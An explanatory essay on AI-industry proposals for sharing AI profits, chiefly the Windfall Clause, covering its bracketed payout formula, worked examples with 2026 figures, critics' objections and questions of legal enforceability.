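# Windfall clauses, capped profits and other proposals from the AI industry and its donors for sharing AI gains

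## What the proposals are and what critics say is wrong with them

Since 2016, people who build or fund advanced artificial intelligence have proposed several ways to share the money they expect it to make. The best known are the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI firm would promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous; OpenAI's capped profit, which limited what its investors could earn; national funds that would hold company shares for the public; and a basic income, meaning regular cash for everyone without conditions. Most of these remain proposals, though OpenAI adopted its cap in 2019 and dropped it in 2025. Critics object that such schemes let rich people and companies decide what they owe everyone else, when in a democracy elected governments should decide that.

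### Why the gains might go to a few owners

Most people live off wages. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners as profits, dividends and similar income (CBS News, *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy*, 2026). When software takes over a clerk's job, the value of the work becomes profit for the employer, revenue for the software's maker or lower prices for customers.

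The US labour share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). A separate Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). These figures don't show that AI is to blame. The fall began long before chatbots, and Crosby's list of possible causes includes globalisation, gig work and the decline of unions as well as technology.

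Pay can also rise while labour's share of income falls. Suppose an economy doubles from 100 to 200 while total wages rise from 60 to 90. Workers earn 50% more, but their share drops from 60% to 45%. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises the real wage and lowers the labour share if firms can swap AI for workers fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1). If the two are hard to swap, the labour share rises.

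*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models how far the labour share could fall. It writes the economy's output as Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where K is physical capital, including computer chips and robots, H is human thinking, and G combines human thinking with AI. Production needs both K and G, since G supplies the instructions that machines carry out. If AI remains a tool in human hands, people remain the scarce input and the labour share settles at some ordinary level. The same happens if AI takes over some essential tasks completely and leaves others to people, though inequality may rise for a long time before then. The labour share heads towards zero only when AI can do every essential task. Even then, AI developers may not be the lasting winners, because software is easy to copy. In the model, software's share of income also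 shrinks eventually, perhaps after a surge, and nearly all income goes to the owners of chips and robots. A tax on AI services alone would then bring in less and less.

The case for drastic measures depends on a forecast of full automation that economists dispute. Some of the people proposing the measures strongly believe the forecast. Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm was an early investor in OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that AI could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030 and that the balance between labour and capital income would shift dramatically.

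A high capital share leads to inequality because few people own much capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US values of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest tenth of Americans hold 93% of all equities, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

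Market concentration, where a handful of firms make most of an industry's sales, could further narrow the group that gains from AI. A leading AI model is very expensive to train but cheap to offer to one more customer, which favours firms that are already large. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, add that general-purpose systems can apply what they learn in one field to others, which gives a large firm reason to enter many lines of business. But they note that if skills transfer badly between fields, AI might instead produce a separate monopoly in each industry, and that economists are far from agreed. One response is to tax monopoly profits, and *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) compares taxes on these profits and on workers that would leave nobody worse off.

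Investors are already betting that the gains from AI will be concentrated. Seven American technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, up from just over a fifth in 2022 (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). But share prices reflect investors' hopes for future profits. Zuckerman also observed in August 2026 that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic seemed to have struggled to turn a profit, and a profit-sharing scheme can't distribute anything until companies make profits.

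### The schemes in date order

In January 2016 Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, offered to fund a five-year study that would give a group of Americans enough to live on, without conditions. His blog post *Basic Income* (Altman, 2016) predicted that some version of this would arrive nationally as technology eliminated traditional jobs. By May the project had a research director, Elizabeth Rhodes, and plans for a pilot in Oakland, California. *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (Altman, 2016), written with Rhodes and Matt Krisiloff, conceded that a basic income looked hard to afford at the time but argued that the technology that made it necessary would also make it affordable.

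In March 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a company that could take investors' money. It capped its first backers' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything beyond that to the nonprofit, which also kept control (OpenAI 2019). Those backers included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a technology investor who sat on the nonprofit's board. In October 2025 OpenAI exchanged the capped interests for ordinary shares with no cap.

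The Windfall Clause followed in 2020, from six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. A firm that signed would owe large sums only if its yearly profit passed about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had earned so much. They thank five funders:

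- Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed chiefly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna
- the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI
- the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on threats to human survival
- OpenAI
- the European Research Council, which spends public money

Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author, gave an OpenAI email address for correspondence.

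Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an American Equity Fund in a personal essay in 2021. Large companies would pay a yearly tax, in shares, worth 2.5% of their market value. Private landowners would also pay a tax, and the fund would pay every adult citizen. Unlike the Windfall Clause or the profit cap, this plan needs an act of Congress.

The study Altman asked for in 2016 became a trial by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that grew out of the Y Combinator project and has Altman as one of its funders. The trial paid low-income adults $1,000 a month and began publishing results in 2024. Because the money went only to people with low incomes, it was strictly a guaranteed income rather than a basic income.

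In 2026, public wealth funds became a live political topic. A public wealth fund owns company shares on behalf of citizens and can pay them dividends. In April OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper that called for a national fund, paid for partly by AI companies, along with taxes on automated labour and trials of a 32-hour week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). In a passage quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI makes the unusual admission that the gains might concentrate "within a small number of firms like OpenAI". The company is also once again paying for research on how to share AI's proceeds, with grants of up to $100,000, plus credit for using its models, offered to people who would develop the paper's ideas further.

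In June Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill that would make AI companies hand over half their stock. About seven in ten Americans surveyed that month liked the idea (Schena 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*), and President Trump spoke of a meeting with AI executives about "giving back something to the public". The idea of a citizens' fund originated outside the AI industry. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and *Social Wealth Fund for America*, a plan from the think tank People's Policy Project, would give every American one share that they could not sell.

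### The charge

Critics object to who funds the proposals as well as to what they contain. Much of the writing on how to share AI's gains comes from companies that hope to earn them, or from researchers supported by those companies and a small circle of wealthy donors. Critics say this work leans towards things a company can do by itself, such as adopting a formula, signing a contract, setting up a charitable foundation or running a cash experiment. It gives less attention to taxation and democratic control, which are how societies normally settle such matters. They add that a promise to give later may help a firm fend off taxes and regulation now. Even if the firm keeps its promise, the public gets a gift on the donor's terms when it might have had a legal right to a share. The critics can point to the Windfall Clause report, in which O'Keefe and colleagues mention, as one reason for a firm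 to sign, that governments may be "less likely to excessively tax or expropriate firms" that have done so. The report also says that taxes tend to do less good than the best philanthropy.

The charge fits some schemes better than others. O'Keefe and colleagues say they are "thoroughly supportive of public solutions", Altman's 2021 fund is itself a pair of taxes, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) invites others to choose among its ideas "through the democratic process". *Democratising AI* (2023) also gives a reason for having something besides taxes. It presents the Windfall Clause as a middle way because taxation might not cope with the profits of an AI monopoly.

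### Taxing the gains or spreading the ownership

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, where the Windfall Clause originated, argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that both the Clause and a basic income act too late. By the time such payments are needed, the owners of AI may be strong enough to avoid paying, and citizens may be too weak to insist because nobody needs their labour any more.

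Their alternative is predistribution, a term coined by the political scientist Jacob Hacker. In *The Predistribution Solution*, Vogel and Malhotra (2025) write that redistribution takes from some people and gives to others, while predistribution tries to make opportunities, resources and power more equal to begin with, for example through education. For AI, the most direct version is to spread ownership of companies and machines before they become very valuable.

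Taxing capital income and sharing ownership of capital can, in theory, produce the same incomes. Suppose one person in a group of ten owns all the machines and earns 100 a year from them. The government could tax half of that and divide it equally among the ten, leaving the owner with 55 and the others with 5 each. A public fund that owned half the machines and paid out its earnings equally would have the same result. In Growiec and colleagues' model, too, a tax on capital income paid out in equal sums narrows income gaps just as shared ownership does.

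If the machines later earn 200, the fund's payments double without a vote, while a fixed cash benefit stays at 5 until politicians raise it. The owner has an incentive to lobby against that increase, hide profits or move the machines abroad. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect shared ownership to hold up better, provided people cannot sell or accumulate their stakes, since ownership would otherwise become concentrated again.

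Huang and Manning's argument has a gap, because somebody already owns the AI companies and a public fund would have to buy or take their shares. Sanders would take them through a levy and Altman's 2021 plan through a yearly tax, and either one requires a government strong enough to make powerful owners pay. Prior ownership would still require that fight, but earlier, when the public might still win it. Huang and Manning accept taxes on AI profits as one way to finance a fund, and they grant that a basic income would count as predistribution if it came early enough for people to invest in themselves.

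### Four questions to ask of each scheme

The proposals differ too much for one verdict on whether the critics are right, but the criticism can be divided into four questions that apply to every proposal.

- Who sets the amount? It might be a legislature, a contract that the firm helped to write, or the firm's own board, and whoever sets the figure may also be able to lower it later.
- Who can enforce it? A tax authority can seize assets. A promise to donate needs somebody with the legal standing, the money and the will to sue.
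- Who receives it? AI firms sell to the whole world and may displace workers anywhere, yet a national fund pays only its own citizens. A charity can give across borders, but nobody has a right to its grants.
- Who keeps control of the technology and the money? People can receive a dividend and still have no say in what an AI company builds. Sanders's bill aims at government oversight as well as income, whereas the Windfall Clause would leave a firm's management where it was.

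## How the Windfall Clause would calculate what a firm owes

Under the Windfall Clause, a firm would agree to a formula for its donations long before it owed anything. This formula, called the Windfall Function, converts the firm's profit for the year, measured as a share of gross world product (GWP), into the sum it must donate. O'Keefe and colleagues offer one version as a "proof of concept" and say the ideal one might differ greatly from it.

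Profit here means income before income tax. Ideally the firm would report it together with its subsidiaries' earnings, so that moving profit to another company in the same group would not reduce what it owes. The GWP figure would come from a body named in the contract, such as the World Bank.

### Six properties of a good formula

O'Keefe and colleagues want the Windfall Function to have six properties.

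- Transparency: outsiders should find it easy to work out what a firm owes and whether it has paid. Courts are more likely to enforce clear terms, and the public is more likely to give a firm credit for a promise that people can check.
- Scale-sensitivity: the sum should depend on the size of the world economy. A profit that looks extraordinary today could look modest in a much larger economy, and AI might produce that growth.
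- Adequacy: the payments should be big enough to make a real difference to the unemployment and inequality that motivate the Clause.
- Pre-windfall commitment: a firm should owe small sums as its profits approach the windfall level. Both sides then get some practice while little money is at stake, and the firm will find it harder to argue later that it never meant the contract to bind it.
- Incentive alignment: a firm that earns more should always keep more. If the bill jumped at some point, the firm would have a reason to hold its profits just below that point, for instance by buying equipment it didn't need.
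- Competitiveness: a signatory, meaning a firm that has signed, should still be able to invest and keep up with rivals that haven't. Otherwise the Clause could help the less generous firms win.

The rates need to be high enough to raise adequate funds but low enough to keep firms competitive. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that a firm pay very little until its profits are so large that it has plainly already beaten its competitors.

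### The four brackets

The illustrative function has brackets, like an income tax. A firm gives nothing on profit up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% of the profit between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, 20% of the profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. If p is the firm's profit and W(p) is what it owes, both as percentages of GWP, then:

- W(p) = 0 when p is 0.1 or less
- W(p) = 0.01 × (p − 0.1) when p is between 0.1 and 1
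- W(p) = 0.009 + 0.2 × (p − 1) when p is between 1 and 10
- W(p) = 1.809 + 0.5 × (p − 10) when p is above 10

The numbers 0.009 and 1.809 are what the firm already owes on the brackets below.

The percentages are marginal rates, which apply only to the profit inside each bracket, so the average rate (the total bill divided by the total profit) is always lower. In a world economy of $100 trillion, the 20% bracket starts at $1 trillion of profit. A firm earning exactly $1 trillion owes $9 billion. If it earns another $10 billion, it owes $2 billion more and keeps the other $8 billion. If the 20% applied to its whole profit, the extra $10 billion would raise its bill from $9 billion to $202 billion, leaving the firm with less than if it had not earned the extra money.

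In the first of the report's two worked examples, a firm's profit equals 2% of GWP. The firm owes nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the remaining 1%. The total is 0.209% of GWP, about a tenth of its profit. The average rate rises slowly with profit, reaching 16% for a firm earning 5% of GWP and 18% for one earning 10%.

In the second example, a hypothetical firm makes $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when the world economy is worth $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion, and $464 billion on the last $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488.12 billion. If the world economy were twice as large, the same $5 trillion would not reach the 20% bracket, and the firm would owe about $45 billion.

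The $488 billion is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, but whether it is adequate depends on how many people share it. If the world had ten billion people by then, an equal split would give each of them about $49 for the year. The same sum could pay about 41 million people $1,000 a month, the amount in OpenResearch's trial.

The report compares its rates with what companies already pay, rather than deriving them from an estimate of what displaced workers would need. A typical company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms by revenue, gives about 1% of its pre-tax earnings to charity, and the 20% rate is just under the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%. O'Keefe and colleagues defend the 50% rate by arguing that a firm with profits above 10% of GWP would have few competitors left. Even with a high profit margin of 20%, its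 sales would equal half of the world's output.

### What the formula would yield in 2026

In 2018 the only firm above the 0.1% line was Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, which made about $111 billion in profit, or 0.129% of GWP, and would have owed roughly $250 million. Apple came second with $59.5 billion, about 0.07% of GWP, and would have owed nothing. Both profit figures are after tax, so they understate what the Clause would count.

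The threshold has since risen with the world economy. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projected world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which draws on the October edition, gives a little over $128 trillion. On the later figure, a firm starts to owe money when its yearly profit passes $128 billion, and the 20% bracket starts at $1.28 trillion.

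Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips for AI data centres, is now past the first of these thresholds or close to it. It earned $65.3 billion after tax in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is half the yearly threshold. The company forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter. If it meets the forecast and keeps the same profit margin, its profit for the two quarters will total about $139 billion.

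Four quarters like the October one would give Nvidia $261 billion in profit. It would then owe 1% of the amount above $128 billion, which is $1.33 billion, or about half a percent of its profit. It would owe more if the calculation used operating income, which is profit before interest and tax. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) puts operating income at $77.5 billion for the quarter, and at that rate Nvidia would owe about $1.8 billion a year. In the same quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, or about $1.33 billion every four days.

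The table applies the function to a world economy of $128 trillion.

| Yearly profit | Share of GWP | Amount owed | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $128 billion | 0.1% | $0 | 0% |
| $256 billion | 0.2% | $1.3 billion | 0.5% |
| $1.28 trillion | 1% | $11.5 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.56 trillion | 2% | $268 billion | 10.5% |
| $6.4 trillion | 5% | $1.04 trillion | 16.2% |
| $12.8 trillion | 10% | $2.32 trillion | 18.1% |

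These sums depend on how economists measure the world economy. The figures so far convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. Economists also use purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in poorer countries. The IMF puts world output in 2026 at $222.8 trillion by that measure. Using this measure in the contract would cut Nvidia's bill from $1.33 billion to under $400 million. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that people could dispute the true GWP but think naming an expert body in advance would keep disputes rare, though the contract would also need to name the measure.

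The formula also depends only on the size of a firm's profit, not its source, so an oil company could owe money under it. In a shorter paper on the proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues describe a windfall more narrowly, as profit that a firm could not earn without transformative breakthroughs in AI. Ignoring the source makes the sum easier to calculate, and it means the Clause could cover a chipmaker as well as a chatbot developer. If Growiec and colleagues are right that the owners of chips and robots would eventually receive nearly all income, a Clause that only AI developers had signed would miss most of the money.

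Some critics doubt that any firm will earn enough to owe a serious amount. O'Keefe and colleagues grant that the necessary profits are hard to imagine but reply that they designed the Clause for such unlikely cases. Nvidia's results make those cases look less remote. Its quarterly profit roughly doubled in a year, and three more doublings would carry it past the threshold of 1% of gross world product (GWP), though companies rarely sustain that pace. Nvidia's growth also weakens the report's assumption that a signatory would get plenty of practice with small payments before the large ones began, because a firm growing that fast would go from 0.1% to 1% of GWP in a little over three years.

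### Share prices rise before profits do

A company's owners can become very rich on hopes of future profit while the company earns little or nothing. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and the company ended the first day worth about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. Under the illustrative function, Anthropic would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed $128 billion, about 7% of that value. Its founders, staff and early investors could sell their shares long before then without ever contributing anything through the Clause.

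The gap is even wider near the windfall line. Suppose investors value a firm at 20 times its yearly profit. When its profit reaches $1.28 trillion, its shares are worth $25.6 trillion, a fifth of everything the world produces in a year. The firm owes $11.5 billion for that year, because none of its profit is subject to the 20% rate yet.

Early shareholders would bear some of the cost, because buyers should expect a signatory to give away part of any windfall and so pay less for its shares. If half of a firm's share price rests on the hope that it will one day earn 2% of GWP, and the Clause would take about a tenth of that profit, the price should be about 5% lower from the start. This would make the sellers slightly less rich, but nobody else would receive any money until the profits arrived. If they never did, the public would get nothing, even though people who sold at the top would keep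 their gains.

This limits what the Clause can do about the concentration of wealth, one of the main reasons O'Keefe and colleagues give for it. They worry that great wealth could give AI companies' shareholders lasting political power. Shareholders can borrow against their shares, or sell some of them to pay for lobbying, well before the company reports a windfall.

### Reinvestment, several winners and uneven years

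A firm can also keep its profit low by spending more. Wages, research and rented computing power count as costs in the year the firm pays for them, and the firm can write off the price of a data centre over several years. An AI company that puts all its revenue into better models may therefore grow enormously while reporting little profit.

The Clause would add to the temptation to spend money inside the company instead of reporting it as profit. American companies already pay 21% of their profit in federal tax, which leaves 79 cents of each dollar. A signatory would keep roughly 60 cents of an extra dollar of profit in the Clause's 20% bracket and about 30 cents in the 50% bracket. (The exact figures depend on how much of the donation it can deduct from its taxable income, and US law limits the deduction to 10% of that income.) In the 50% bracket, spending the dollar inside the company would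 therefore cost shareholders only about 30 cents, and a manager might well prefer a new laboratory or higher pay for executives.

Much of this spending would be legitimate. O'Keefe and colleagues want signatories to keep investing, since a firm that earned 1% of GWP would matter to the growth of the whole economy, and good investments produce later profits that the Clause would catch. But useful investment is hard to distinguish from waste or empire-building. The report's main safeguard is that the obligation rises smoothly with profits, so there is no obvious point at which to start avoiding it and no incentive to stop just short of a threshold. Even so, each dollar of spending costs shareholders less when the firm's profits are in a higher bracket.

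The brackets also work poorly if AI produces several winners. Six firms that each earned 0.9% of GWP would together make $6.9 trillion a year in today's economy and owe $61 billion. A single firm with the same total profit would owe $1.14 trillion. The public could lose just as many jobs in either case, and the six firms might have much the same shareholders, since large investors usually own shares in all the leading companies. The illustrative function suits a monopoly but raises little from an oligopoly, a market that a handful of firms share, even though O'Keefe and colleagues consider that a likely structure for the AI industry.

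Uneven profits have a similar effect. A firm that earned 2% of GWP one year and nothing the next would owe $268 billion, but if it earned 1% in both years, it would owe $23 billion in total. Signatories would therefore have a strong reason to move income from good years to bad ones if they could. A contract could avoid this by averaging profits over several years, though the money would then arrive later.

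### Other triggers and other ways to pay

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to vary the function. The simplest is to change the thresholds and rates, and small changes to these can greatly alter what a firm owes. If the 20% rate began at 0.1% of GWP, Nvidia would owe about $27 billion on a profit of $261 billion, twenty times what it would owe under the version in the report. A firm would be far less willing to sign that contract. The rate could also rise smoothly instead of in brackets, but the public would find such a formula harder to follow.

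They also consider adjusting the terms to each firm's prospects when it signs. A firm with a good chance of a windfall could commit to a smaller share, because it is more likely to have to pay. A 20% commitment from a firm with a 1% chance of a windfall has the same expected cost as a 2% commitment from a firm with a 10% chance. This may be fair to the firms, but it would do little for the public, since the firms most likely to earn a windfall would owe the smallest share of it.

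O'Keefe and colleagues call market value an "especially promising" trigger. It would deal with the gap between profits and share prices, and a company can't easily push its own share price down without angering its shareholders. But a firm might owe money in a year when it made no profit. A yearly charge of 1% of market value would have cost Anthropic $17.5 billion in cash at its first-day share price.

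A firm could solve that problem by paying in shares, which takes no cash out of the business. Suppose a company has 900 million shares and creates another 100 million for a charity. The charity now owns a tenth of the company and will get a tenth of any dividends. The other shareholders bear the cost, because each of their shares now represents a smaller part of the company. O'Keefe and colleagues would make the charity's shares non-voting to avoid legal complications, so this version would not change who controls the technology.

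Payment in shares may also help a signatory compete for investment. A cash obligation works like a tax on future profits, so investors might prefer a rival that hadn't signed. If the charity held ordinary shares, the company could offer new investors preferred shares, whose holders are paid first when profits are distributed. This would largely protect the new investors from the Clause, but could leave the charity with less.

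A firm could arrange this in advance with contingent convertible bonds, which are debt that turns into shares if a specified event occurs. The firm would give the bonds to a nonprofit when it signed the Clause, and they would convert only if the firm's profits reached the windfall level. The nonprofit would hold a financial claim from the first day, rather than the promise of future donations it gets under the basic Clause. But because conversion would still depend on profits, shareholders could grow rich from a rising share price for years before the bonds converted.

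Another variant limits the total dividends any one share can ever earn, with the excess going to the Clause. It resembles the cap OpenAI placed on its investors' returns, and it targets the fortunes of individual shareholders more directly. O'Keefe and colleagues note that it would create a class of shareholders who could never receive another dividend. A cap on dividends alone would also be easy to get around, because companies can reward shareholders by buying back their shares. Nvidia's dividend of 25 cents a share costs it about $6 billion a quarter, so most of the $28.1 billion it returned to shareholders must have gone on buybacks. A workable cap would have to count buybacks and whatever shareholders made by selling their shares to others.

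A charge on market value, paid in shares, best fits how AI fortunes have grown so far. Altman's American Equity Fund would work this way, but as a compulsory tax. Under a voluntary version, a firm would give up part of its ownership every year, starting now. By contrast, much of the Clause's appeal to companies is that it costs them almost nothing unless they succeed on a scale that no company ever has.

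## Whether firms would sign the Windfall Clause and be held to it

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that companies have reason to sign the Windfall Clause because their reputations would improve the day they signed, while they would pay much later, if at all. This delay also causes most of the Clause's legal problems, because a company that has become enormously rich may not want to keep a promise it made when a windfall looked unlikely.

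### What a firm would gain and what it would cost

Customers may prefer a company that has promised to share its success, and governments may treat it more gently. The benefit to recruitment could matter more, since AI companies compete for a small number of researchers. Staff at Google and Microsoft have protested against some uses of their work, which O'Keefe and colleagues take as a sign that many top researchers want to work for a responsible firm. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. AI companies may not save as much, because they often pay staff partly in shares, and the Clause would make those shares less valuable.

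Companies have also offered to share a windfall to calm their critics. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, earned so much during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

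O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the cost of signing for their hypothetical firm, which earns $5 trillion in 2060 and owes $488 billion. They assume that the firm would owe the same sum every year from then on, and that in 2019 it had a 1% chance of such success. Because money due later is worth less today, they take 10% off each payment for every year of waiting. The payments together are then worth $64.9 billion in 2019, and a 1% chance of having to make them costs $649 million. By comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million that year (all these sums are in 2010 dollars). O'Keefe and colleagues multiply by 0.9 for each year of waiting. Dividing by 1.1, the more usual method, raises the cost of signing to about $1.1 billion.

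Ramiro, a commenter on the report's online announcement, *FHI Report*, consulted accountants and concluded that international accounting rules would probably let a company leave the promise out of its annual report because the liability is so remote.

The expected cost of signing stays low only while a windfall is unlikely and far away. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' method, a firm with a 50% chance of reaching the same profits in five years would face an expected cost of about $1.4 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want firms to sign before any firm has a clear prospect of a windfall.

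Some people worry that a firm that signed would seem to be boasting that it expected to become enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that directors who expected a windfall should be less willing to sign, so a signature is evidence that the firm doesn't expect one soon. If they are right, the firms that sign will tend to be the ones that never have to pay.

### Whether directors may promise the money

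Directors of an American company must act in its interests, so a shareholder might sue them for promising away its profits. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where, under the business judgment rule, judges rarely second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and with reasonable care. Delaware courts also expect corporate gifts to be reasonable in size, and they look to the tax code's 10% limit on deductible gifts for guidance. In the only Delaware case on the point, the court approved a settlement that included gifts to a museum. One side valued the gifts at 7% of the company's net income, and the other at 15% to 17%.

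Payments under the Clause could go well above that range. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm signed. Their shorter paper compares the promise to share options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax, although investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year. Paying him $5.3 billion in 2005 would have been absurd, but granting the options was reasonable because they were worth far less at the time.

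Shareholders would also normally have only three years from the signing to sue, because Delaware courts do not treat each later payment under a contract as a new wrong. After that, a judge would be reluctant to take money from a charity that had a contractual right to it.

These arguments are strongest for a firm that signs early. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that directors might breach their duties if they signed when windfall profits were imminent. Nvidia's directors would find it harder to call the expected cost small now than in 2020. Chinese law may be more favourable to signing, since it requires companies to "bear social responsibilities", though O'Keefe and colleagues stress that none of them is an expert on it.

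### Ways out of the contract

Counting a whole group's profits would stop a signatory from hiding them in a subsidiary. O'Keefe and colleagues would also bind the parent company, so that sister companies would be covered too. American multinationals used to postpone tax by leaving profits abroad, but the Clause could count such profits immediately.

A firm might instead pay its profits to shareholders before its payment under the Clause came due. If the Clause were a binding contract, this would be illegal, because a company can pay dividends only from what is left after allowing for its debts. John Bridge, who studied the Clause as a law student, agrees in *England & Wales & Windfalls* that early dividends are not a serious problem under English law.

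Selling the technology to a firm that hasn't signed is a more promising way to escape the Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an XYZ Corp. with AI assets worth $X trillion, two-thirds of which would go to the Clause and one-third to shareholders. (This is a much higher rate than in their illustrative formula.) If X is 3, the shareholders' part is worth $1 trillion. Suppose a buyer outside the Clause offers $2.4 trillion for the assets. The sale price counts as XYZ's profit, so two-thirds of it would go to the Clause, leaving the shareholders with only $0.8 trillion. They come out ahead only if the buyer pays more than $3 trillion, in which case the Clause also receives more than the $2 trillion it would have got without the sale.

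This reasoning fails if the assets sell for too little because few people know what they are worth. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, Bridge describes a majority shareholder who believes, though hardly anyone else does, that one division of a company has an 80% chance of producing a windfall soon. The shareholder makes the company sell the division to a firm that hasn't signed the Clause, in exchange for shares in that firm, which the company then passes on to its own shareholders. If the price were $50 billion, the company would owe nothing under the Clause on a profit of that size in today's economy, and the original shareholders would own part of the buyer when the windfall arrived.

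Courts might also be unable to hold a firm with a windfall to the clause. The firm would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, able to outspend the distributor on lawyers or to bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing a country with strong courts, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor a stake in the firm. They also suggest giving the distributor access to any AI that could help the firm in court, but a firm willing to bribe a judge would be unlikely to hand over its best legal AI. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the rule of law depends on much more than their contract.

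### What a court could order

Bridge worries mainly that even an honest court could do little for the distributor. In English law the usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, a sum that puts the injured side in the position it would have been in if the contract had been kept. He sees no special difficulty if a firm has already earned its windfall and refuses to pay. He is more concerned about a firm that breaks the contract earlier, for instance by selling its technology, when the distributor has lost only a chance of future money.

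English courts can put a value on a lost chance, but they award nothing for "remote speculation". The distributor would have to convince a judge that a single company was about to earn the equivalent of 1% of the world's output, and much of the evidence would be in the company's own files. Nvidia's recent profits might make such a claim more believable than it was when Bridge wrote, but the distributor would still have to prove it for a particular piece of technology.

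A court can also order specific performance, which means making the firm do what it promised. English courts won't do this if the promise was purely a gift, and they may refuse if they think money would be adequate compensation. They also won't force a firm to break a contract with a third party who acted in good faith. A firm that broke its promise by selling its technology to an innocent buyer would therefore be protected from such an order.

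Bridge concludes that firms would often be tempted by "efficient breach", which means breaking a contract because it costs less than keeping it. If the Clause would cost a firm $100 billion and the firm had a 60% chance of losing in court, breaking the contract would cost it an expected $60 billion plus legal fees. Keeping the promise is cheaper only if the firm is almost certain to lose and to pay in full. Bridge acknowledges that this calculation leaves out the goodwill a firm would lose and the possibility that its managers sincerely want to share the money.

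He suggests several ways to strengthen the contract:

- A panel of experts could decide how much the distributor had lost, though the firm would want to appoint people who were sceptical about AI.
- The contract could state that both sides consider a windfall a realistic prospect. O'Keefe suggested this to Bridge, who thinks an English court would probably refuse to enforce it because the resulting damages would look like a penalty.
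- The distributor could give the firm something in return, so that the promise was no longer purely a gift.
- The firm could promise a special class of shares instead of cash. Courts are readier to order a firm to hand over something that nobody can buy elsewhere.

American law may make the Clause easier to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American courts have traditionally favoured promises to charities, and that some will enforce them even if the charity gave nothing in return. American contract law also includes a general duty of good faith, which a sale designed to defeat the Clause could breach. English judges have been hostile to such duties. But Bridge expects the rules on damages to be similar across common-law countries. He was still a student, and recommends getting an experienced barrister's opinion in case he might have missed something.

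Competition law is another problem if many firms sign. Bridge sees a small risk that Britain's competition authority would treat the Clause as an anti-competitive agreement between rivals, especially if signatories publicly urged others to join. The agreements would then be void, and the firms could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Bridge therefore advises signatories not to publicise the Clause loudly, but a firm that followed this advice would lose much of the goodwill it hoped to gain by signing.

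### Investors may prefer a firm that hasn't signed

To stop investors from favouring rivals that hadn't signed, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that signatories pay in non-voting shares and offer new investors preferred shares, which have an earlier claim on profits.

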